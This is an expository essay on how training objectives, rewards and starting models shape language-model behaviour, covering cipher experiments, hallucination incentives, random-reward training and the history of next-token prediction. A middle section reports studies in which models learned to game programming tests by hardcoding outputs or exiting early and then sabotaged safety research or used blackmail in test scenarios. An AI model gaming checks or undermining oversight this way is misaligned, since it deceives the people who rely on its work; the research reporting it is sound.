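Outside researchers could not retrain GPT-4 on a different objective, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested premise 1 by prediction in *Embers of Autoregression*. They argue that understanding a language model should start from the problem it was built to solve, next-word prediction on Internet text. They compare this approach to explanations in biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year and must find them months later, does better on spatial memory tests than a related jay that relies less on stored seeds.

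A next-word predictor gives high probability to likely text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that GPT-4 would be more accurate when the correct answer was likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "Well" into "Jryy". The decoding procedure is the same for a sensible sentence and for a jumble of words. But GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability word sequence, and only 13 percent when it was a low-probability one.

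*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the prediction to a Bayesian analysis of next-token prediction. As a simplified example, suppose a model's imperfect reading of the cipher favours the correct answer over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong answer is 1,000 times as likely to occur in ordinary text. Combining the two ratios makes the wrong answer 100 times as probable as the correct one. If the correct answer is also ordinary text, the second ratio is much smaller, so the reading of the cipher decides the outcome.

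The effect also appeared when GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words. Its accuracy was 97 percent if the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent if it was an unlikely one. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. Ciphers with a shift of 13 are more than 100 times as common online as those with a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" at a shift of 13, but at a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

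Later models do much better on the task itself. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models from several companies on seven-letter words at every shift from 1 to 25. With a short prompt, GPT-4o decoded 79.5 percent of them. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning, decoded between 93.6 and 98.4 percent, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. All the words came from the most probable group, so the test did not measure whether the gap between likely and unlikely answers has closed.

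McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured that gap in o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. In all four tasks they tried, it also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

Task frequency had a much weaker effect on o1-preview than on older models. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy, and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 percent. A difference reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list better alphabetically than in reverse.

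The researchers think reinforcement learning on reasoning problems caused the improvement and next-word prediction caused the remaining sensitivity. This is plausible, but the same explanation could have fit any result from a small improvement to an almost complete one. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, so nobody outside the company can separate the two influences. The figures are evidence only about how training shaped GPT-4 and o1-preview, and current models may do far better, especially if they can write and run a decoding program.

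Tokenization is a rival explanation. A language model receives whole tokens, so its input does not directly show how words are spelled. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on tasks such as counting the characters in a string or recognizing a palindrome, using both English words and random strings of the same length. If unfamiliarity were the main difficulty, the random strings should have been harder. After correction for multiple testing, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier.

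Larni and colleagues attribute this to how tokenizers split text. English words averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings 1.9, so splitting the random strings into tokens left more of their spelling visible. Accuracy at counting characters without a reasoning mode fell from 97.7 percent for one-token English words to 46.2 percent for those with six or more tokens, although words with more tokens also tend to be longer.

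The tokenizer is a design choice separate from the loss, and it probably accounts for some of the difficulty of ciphers, which require attention to single letters. It is a poor explanation for the word-reversal result, because a model can reverse a list of words without knowing how they are spelled. Larni and colleagues also varied the input, while the main finding in *Embers of Autoregression* concerns the output. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input had less influence than that of the output.

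The cipher experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from the loss and how much from the data, because it included no model trained with a different loss on the same Internet text. Such a model might also do badly on rare word sequences. McCoy and colleagues treat the training task, the training distribution and the architecture as separate influences. Either explanation is compatible with premise 1, because an objective includes its data.

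### Why language models guess

Language models sometimes produce confident, plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute such errors to pretraining, and their persistence to the way people grade models afterwards.

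Their result about pretraining holds even if the training text contains no errors. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its pretraining loss would be very high because its output would look nothing like the text. Errors are therefore not inevitable for language models, but they arise when a model is trained to match the distribution of a large body of text from limited data.

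The proof compares generating statements with judging them. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Build a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from E. The language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues show that

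> the model's rate of generating errors ≥ 2 × its misclassification rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives them. They argue that δ is small after pretraining.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test. If the model rejects valid statements, the accepted statements have only part of the training distribution's probability. When δ is small, they have about the same share of the model's probability, and rejected statements have the rest. Few rejected statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of that remaining probability goes to errors.

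When a model is asked for someone's birthday, one date is correct and 364 are incorrect. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misjudges 20 percent of the statements on the test and δ is 0, it generates errors at least 39 percent of the time. The bound also covers facts that follow no pattern and so have to be memorized. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday questions.

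Lack of data partly explains a model's errors. A model that matched an error-free training distribution exactly would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of text. No objective can teach a model a birthday that its data do not contain, but the objective influences what the model does when it lacks the fact. A model that matches its training text produces dates about as often as the text does, whether or not it has learned the right ones.

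The theorem applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it predicts from left to right, so replacing next-token prediction with another such method would not avoid the problem.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model is 60 percent sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, the 60 percent guess would earn 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and the model would do better to abstain. In general, if an error loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 75 percent when c is 3.

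Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models that differ only in what they do when unsure. The one that always guesses gets the higher score on most current benchmarks. This is an argument about incentives, and for many models benchmarks affect training only indirectly, through developers who tune for them. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the scoring affects training directly because the right-or-wrong mark is the reward. Fine-tuning on human preferences has reduced some hallucinations, though raters' preferences can also encourage sycophancy, or agreeing with the user.

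In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive by varying the reward for abstaining, r, between runs. They trained two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on medical entrance exam questions, each with four possible answers and an added "I don't know" option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1.

A model with probability p of being right gets 2p − 1 on average by answering, so answering is the better choice when p is greater than (1 + r)/2. The table gives this threshold beside the results.

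| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence at which answering pays | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Granite: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the threshold equals the chance of picking the right option at random, so abstaining gains nothing, and neither model abstained. As the reward rose, both models abstained more. Before this training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen had answered 67.5 percent of questions correctly and 32.5 percent incorrectly. With a reward of 0.3, its wrong answers fell to 10.3 percent and its correct answers to 48 percent, so it was right about 82 percent of the time when it answered. Someone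 using the model to look up drug doses might accept fewer correct answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones, but someone entering it in a quiz would not.

Granite's result at 0.3 shows that a system can do well on its training objective without serving the objective's purpose. Before training, Granite answered 46.8 percent of questions correctly, so answering everything would have earned it about −0.06 per question. Abstaining every time earns 0.3, which is a large improvement by the measure used in training but makes the system useless.

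Staying silent on every question is also not the best policy under that reward, because a model that could recognize the questions it was more than 65 percent likely to get right would earn more by answering those. So Granite also failed because training settled on a simple policy and never found the better one. With the same reward, training produced a cautious model from one starting point and a silent one from the other.

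Some models have improved even when trained on random rewards, so a change after training does not prove that the content of the reward caused it. In this experiment, though, both models abstained more with each increase in the reward for abstaining, and the content of the reward is the natural explanation. The test set had only about 100 questions, which is enough to measure the larger differences reliably but not those of a few points.

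On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward for abstaining had no visible effect at first. Granite almost never abstained before training, even when permitted to, and it never abstained after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally, so there was almost no abstention to reinforce. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30 percent of the answers, abstention reached 39 percent after reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5.

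### Identical networks trained by prediction or feedback

The experiments so far measure what systems do. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the networks they trained. They trained three small networks with the same architecture and settings on Brocanto2, an artificial language with a small vocabulary and a fixed grammar. One learned to predict the next token. Another learned to judge whether sentences were grammatical, with the correct answers as feedback. The third learned both tasks at once.

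All three networks learned what their objectives required. The prediction network generated new sentences, 91 percent of which were grammatical. The feedback network reached 100 percent accuracy on the grammar test, and the combined network scored 96 percent at generating sentences and 97 percent at judging them.

The researchers compared the networks' internal activity using a standard method from neuroscience. For each layer, they calculated how much a network's activity differed between the two language items in each pair, then correlated these differences between networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two networks treat the same pairs of items as similar and the same pairs as different.

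| Networks compared | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and feedback | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Combined and prediction | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Combined and feedback | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The prediction and feedback networks had almost nothing in common by this measure, although they shared an architecture and learned the same language. The combined network somewhat resembled both, but was closer to the feedback network.

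Yang and colleagues point out that changing the objective also changed the training inputs and the supervision, because the feedback network received grammaticality labels and the prediction network did not. As with the cipher experiment, the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. Chance may also have contributed, since two networks trained on the same objective from different random starting points would not match perfectly either, and the random seed mattered a good deal in the disentanglement experiments. The figure of 0.08 should be compared with the correlation between two such networks, which could itself be well below 1.

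A comparison with people gives some independent evidence that the difference is more than chance. The researchers scanned the brains of 102 adults on the first of seven days spent learning the same language. Although the adults learned from feedback, the prediction network's internal patterns accounted for the largest unique share of the brain activity that learners had in common. Brain patterns related to the feedback network better predicted which individuals would do best on unfamiliar sentences on the seventh day. These networks had only two hidden layers and learned a miniature language, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a large language model.

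## Evidence that the objective does not settle behaviour alone

Premise 2 is that a different objective tends to give a different system. It would be much weaker if one objective often gave systems that behave differently, or if very different objectives often gave the same result. Researchers have found examples of both, including a model whose mathematics scores rose when coin flips decided its rewards.

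### Whether a reward becomes a goal

The strongest claim for the power of the objective comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximize reward in its environment. A robot rewarded only for a clean kitchen would need to recognize utensils, handle them, remember where they belong, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. On this view, a good enough learner in a rich enough environment acquires all these abilities from one reward. Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience such a learner would need.

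It is a short step from there to the idea that a trained agent has reward as its goal. Alex Turner rejected that step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), and the reason lies in how common training methods work. In a policy-gradient method, the model produces a response, and training changes each parameter by

> learning rate × advantage × slope of the log-probability of that response,

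where the advantage is the amount by which the reward exceeded a baseline, such as the average reward. The reward affects only the size and direction of the change. The model need never receive it as an input or represent it internally.

Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it drops litter in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to that action, and these might amount to clearing litter, heading for bins, or doing what a nearby person seems to approve of. If the robot has never tampered with its reward counter, training has never strengthened tampering, even if tampering would earn the highest reward.

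Turner's argument covers methods such as policy gradients, which might produce a model that aims at reward but do not have to. It does not cover a program that predicts the reward of every available plan and carries out the best one, since that program aims at reward by construction. Silver and colleagues disagree with Turner less than their titles suggest. They describe what a successful reward maximizer would have to be able to do, while Turner describes what training produces. The two accounts can agree about situations like those in training and still differ about new ones.

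### One objective, different behaviour

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it was elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for something other than what its reward was for. This differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct, since an agent that maximized it on the new levels would have taken the coin.

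On the training levels, fetching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, so inductive bias determined which behaviour was learned. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. It depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the initial parameters. The impossibility theorem about disentangled representations also involves several solutions that reach the same loss.

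Langosco and colleagues also found that agents did much better if the coin was placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. The reward rule stayed the same, but the new levels separated the two behaviours. An objective includes its data, so this changed the objective, and CoinRun is better evidence against trusting a reward rule alone than against premise 2. However, a designer has to think of moving the coin, and nobody can list all the features that vary together in a training set, though there are always some.

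Pretraining loss also doesn't fully determine how well a language model performs on downstream tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Hong Liu and colleagues (2022) trained language models on simplified data for which they knew the lowest possible loss. Models that had all reached that loss still differed on downstream tasks. Using a larger model or training for longer after the loss had stopped falling improved the downstream results, and changing the training algorithm also affected them. The better models tended to lie in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Liu and colleagues proved that the random noise in standard stochastic gradient descent favours such regions. The experiment shows that models with equal loss can differ in important ways, but models trained on real text don't reach the lowest possible loss, so it doesn't measure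 how large those differences are in commercial systems.

Models with equal scores can also perform differently after training with the same reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two saved versions, or checkpoints, of OLMo-2, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, both solved 3.5 percent of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other 55 percent.

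### Similar gains from very different rewards

The opposite case, in which different objectives give similar results, challenges premise 2 more directly. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, with several rules for giving a reward of 1 or 0, keeping the problems and other settings the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

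| A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin flip gave almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct marking did, even though a coin flip carries no information about mathematics. The result did not hold for other model families. OLMo-2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

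Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's existing habits. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without code. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3 percent of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

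The researchers then tested whether code caused the improvement. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of a small Llama model from 36.8 to 8.2 percent, so writing code helps only a model that does it well. When they gave the reward for a boxed answer only to responses without Python, the gain disappeared. But under the same restriction, the reward for wrong answers worked just as well on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation. The model may also have learned to repeat itself less.

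### Why random rewards might work

How random rewards could strengthen any habit still needs explaining. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each problem. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When rewards are random, the expected advantage is zero for every response, good or bad, so increases and decreases in the responses' probabilities should cancel on average.

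One proposed answer is clipping, which stops a token's probability from moving too far in one round of training. With the usual setting of 0.2, training stops pushing the probability up once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.8 times that value. Pushes back toward the old value continue, so random pushes tend to return a token to its old probability. But for a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can restrain such a token, so tokens the model already favoured become more likely on average.

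Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards by removing it in three ways. Accuracy no longer rose consistently, although it still went up or down by chance in single runs. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they give clipping as their explanation and warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result from the same model. Training often improved accuracy without clipping and could reduce it with clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less to the learning signal than the rest did. They conclude that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable without providing a useful signal. The two teams used different software and ran few repetitions,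 and random-reward training varies a great deal between runs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Another explanation is memorisation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 percent, so it had very probably seen much of MATH-500 during pretraining. Random rewards might then only make stored answers easier to retrieve, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes.

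To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, so it provided more detailed feedback than the random rewards. Even so, the results fit premise 2 much better than the MATH-500 figures. Shao and colleagues saw something similar on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions were newer than the models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

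Part of the MATH-500 gain may not require training. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much worse with the standard chat format, and that training mostly brought it back to the level it had reached without that format. Shao's team report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt beat the model's default prompt by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers reporting such gains should at least show that reinforcement learning beats better prompting, which needs no training.

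Memory and formatting still don't explain everything. Chen and colleagues got gains from random rewards with a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, and little from a smaller Qwen model that had probably also seen the test. They suggest that strong models benefit more, since random rewards mostly go to correct responses when, for example, 12 of 16 are correct. They measure the signal lost to random marking as c(16 − c)/16, where c is the number of correct responses, so the loss falls from 4 when half are correct to 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 are correct, and it doesn't show why training should improve the model. The Llama example is also imperfect, because both its base model and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

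### What the starting model can reach

Mao and colleagues changed the starting model and kept almost everything else fixed. They used OLMo-2 checkpoints from two stages of training. Pretraining covered about 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and mid-training, a shorter stage, added carefully chosen material, including mathematics. All their arithmetic problems were synthetic, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the results.

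The effect of random rewards depended on how far the model had already been trained. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. At the end of pretraining, accuracy started at 2.5 percent, and correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. A little way into mid-training, accuracy started at 13.5 percent, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points.

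A model's responses also change with its abilities, so random rewards might simply fall on more correct responses at a later checkpoint. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues saved responses from two checkpoints, assigned them random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same data. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over 16 runs.

| Source of the responses | End-of-pretraining model | Early mid-training model |
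|---|---|---|
| End-of-pretraining model | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Early mid-training model | 2.9 | 13.7 |

In both rows, the mid-training model gained more than the other model from the same responses and rewards. The quality of the responses also mattered, since both models gained more from those in the lower row.

The input also mattered. In another experiment, random tokens replaced the question. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step, but never went above 23 percent if the whole prompt was random. Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction brings out abilities the model has but seldom uses, and that some random updates happen to make them easier to use. They acknowledge that the model may only be learning to write out its answers more reliably.

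These gains were unreliable. In the mid-training example, four of eight runs accounted for most of the average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints. The highest figures come from the best of many runs, and someone without an answer key couldn't tell which run to keep. Correct rewards are useful partly because they make success depend much less on luck.

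The random-reward results therefore weaken premise 2 less than the headline figures suggest. Models with similar scores can also solve problems in different ways, which a benchmark that counts only right answers can't show. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code almost all the time. Correct rewards also increased its use of code at first, but the share later fell as the model got better at solving problems in plain language.

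### The same reward under different instructions

A reward can also have different effects depending on what the model reads during training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The models also misbehaved in unrelated situations, including by sabotaging safety research. Using a technique called inoculation prompting, the researchers added an instruction to the training prompt that presented such cheating as acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to cheat, but mostly without the wider misbehaviour.

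Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. A model could earn the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. In some runs, the prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." They tested the trained models in simulated conversations and in two workplace scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules.

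Models that learned to cheat without the added instruction became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining has already linked cheating with bad conduct in general. Rewarding a model for cheating against the designers' wishes may then strengthen the other bad conduct too, whereas cheating with permission is closer to following instructions.

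The size of the effect is uncertain. Without the blackmail scenario, which critics consider unrealistic, learning to cheat raised the average misalignment score only from 0.265 to 0.298. An earlier replication at the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), was less successful. Models from two open families learned to cheat consistently, but their misalignment was inconsistent. In the inoculation tests, the highest misalignment rates in two scenarios came from models that had received inoculation prompts. Each prompt was tested in one run, and Golechha and colleagues agreed in a discussion of the results that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

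In another experiment, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. They were trying to give it a favourable view of cheating before it learned to cheat. The model then described reward hacking approvingly, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation. Its misalignment score, excluding the blackmail scenario, rose by 0.134, about four times the increase in the original model.

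The documents could create a new association, though. Some texts linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that an act's outcomes make it right or wrong. After training on these texts, a model that learned to cheat also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. The same reward had no such effect on the original model. Jose and Stastny conclude that training of this size can add a link between ideas more easily than it can remove one from pretraining. They tested only one model and one set of tasks.

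An instruction in a training prompt is part of the data, so inoculation changes the objective even though the reward rule stays the same. For premise 2, this is another reason to treat the reward rule as only one component. To predict what a model will learn, a designer needs to know the prompts and what the model has already learned, as well as which responses earn a reward.

### How a system was made and what it is

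In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that a language model's training objective does not justify dismissing it as "just" a next-token predictor. He thinks next-token prediction shaped the model's workings but does not describe them, and he compares it to evolution, which selected human beings for survival and reproduction. A person working on a mathematics problem is not thinking about either, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction.

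The essay also compares how models and brains learn. The theory of predictive coding holds that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, and a child may learn addition partly by predicting what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". People don't conclude from this that an adult doing sums is only predicting.

Alexander cites an example from inside a language model, a study at Anthropic of how Claude predicts line breaks. To place a line break, the model has to track how many characters it has already put on the line. It represents such quantities as positions along a curve in a six-dimensional space and compares them by a kind of rotation. The loss rewards correct prediction of the line break but does not specify this method, and other internal methods could have achieved the same loss.

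The argument is good evidence that a simple objective need not produce a simple mechanism, but weaker evidence that the objective has no effect on behaviour. GPT-4 decodes ciphers better when the answer is likely text, an effect of its training in text prediction, even though likelihood is irrelevant to decoding. Alexander's position allows for this, since the essay attributes differences between human and machine thinking to the particular prediction tasks that formed each of them. The evolutionary analogy is also loose, as Alexander acknowledges, because it compares evolution, which produced the brain's learning methods, with next-token prediction, which is itself a learning method. Predictive coding is a closer comparison, but the theory is less firmly established in neuroscience than natural selection is in biology.

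### The objective and the starting model together

The starting model even affects how much damage a faulty reward does. Suppose a program grading answers mistakenly accepts a random fraction a of the wrong ones and rejects a random fraction b of the right ones. The average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is then 1 − a − b. This difference is zero if the program grades by coin flip. If it misjudges 40 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, the difference is 0.2, so learning should be slow but still go the right way.

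*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one Qwen model fits this prediction well. The model reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, against 75.9 percent with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, although the formula gives a difference of 0.4 in that case and predicts slow learning at worst.

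A checker's mistakes are more harmful when the model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic answers also accepted any response containing the word "python". Training with this checker left the model's accuracy at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a sound checker. When the loophole was an opening word, "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A loophole that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it gave too little advantage over answering correctly. The loss of accuracy depended on that advantage multiplied by how often the model produced the trigger before training. If a model never produces the trigger, training cannot reinforce it. Similarly, Granite could not learn to abstain on mathematics problems until it had seen examples of abstention.

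In these experiments the reward has a large effect, but the size and sometimes the direction of that effect depend on the starting model. Premise 2 still holds as a claim about comparisons. With the same data, starting model and training procedure, a different objective tends to produce a different system, provided that the data separate the two objectives and the model already produces some of the behaviour that the new objective favours. The premise doesn't justify predicting a system from its reward rule alone, or assuming that a reward that worked for one model will work for another. For this reason, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families.

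The starting model is the product of an earlier objective. Qwen's habit of writing code and the link between cheating and other misconduct both probably came from pretraining. The pretraining data and next-token prediction together produced the abilities and associations that later rewards strengthened, though some researchers argue that the data matter more. A weak effect from one of these rewards may therefore be evidence of how much of the model's behaviour the pretraining objective had already settled.

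## How next-token prediction came to be chosen

Next-token prediction is now the standard pretraining objective for large language models, but in 2018 it was one of several candidates. For more than a year afterwards, models trained with another candidate, masked prediction, did better on the tests most researchers used.

### Guessing games and early networks

According to *The Objective Wars*, an essay on the history of pretraining objectives, both methods began as guessing games for people. In 1951 Claude Shannon, at Bell Labs, showed people about 100 characters of an English passage and counted how many attempts they needed to guess the next one. From these counts he estimated that each new character leaves a reader with between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin flip. Someone who knew only that there were 27 possible characters, counting the space,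 would face 4.75 bits. Shannon was measuring English rather than training a model, but his measure is essentially the loss now used in next-token prediction, in a different unit.

Two years later Wilson Taylor, a graduate student at the University of Illinois, wanted to measure how hard texts are to read. Taylor's cloze test removes every fifth word from a passage, and the score is the share of blanks that readers fill correctly. Formulas based on syllables and sentence length rated passages by James Joyce and Gertrude Stein as easy, but the cloze test ranked them much harder. Masked prediction trains a neural network on the same kind of exercise.

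In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each word from the few words before it. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, was 10 to 20 percent lower than that of the best models based on counting short word sequences. But training took three weeks on 40 processors, whereas a counting model took minutes to build, so developers of speech recognizers had little reason to switch. The objective was still close to what they needed, because a speech recognizer has to pick the most likely of several similar-sounding words, and a next-word predictor estimates how likely each word is.

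The training objective stopped matching the purpose when researchers began training networks to make predictions in order to use something else the networks learned. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov at Google simplified Bengio's network and trained it to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. He then kept only the list of numbers the network had learned for each word. These lists, called word embeddings, were useful in many other systems. But each word had only one list, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

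In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le pretrained a whole network and then fine-tuned it to classify texts. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the June 2018 paper by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues that introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, lists Dai and Le's work among its closest predecessors. Next-token prediction and the two-stage recipe were therefore already available. Radford and colleagues thought the older networks could use only short stretches of text, and they expected the transformer, a newer architecture, to handle longer ones.

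### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes an early sign that a text predictor might learn more than its training objective specified. Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever and three colleagues trained a network for a month to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network had 4,096 units, which are internal numbers that changed as it processed text. The researchers then used labelled sentences to find a weighted sum of these units that would separate positive opinions from negative ones.

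On a standard sentiment test, this simple classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time, against 90.2 percent for the best earlier system. With 11 labelled examples, a version of it matched one earlier system, and with 232 it matched a stronger one. Both earlier systems had used 6,920.

A single unit carried almost all of the information about sentiment, although sentiment was not part of the loss. The researchers could make the network generate favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit's value. The network probably learned to track the reviewer's opinion because doing so helps to predict the next character, since pleased and angry customers write different things.

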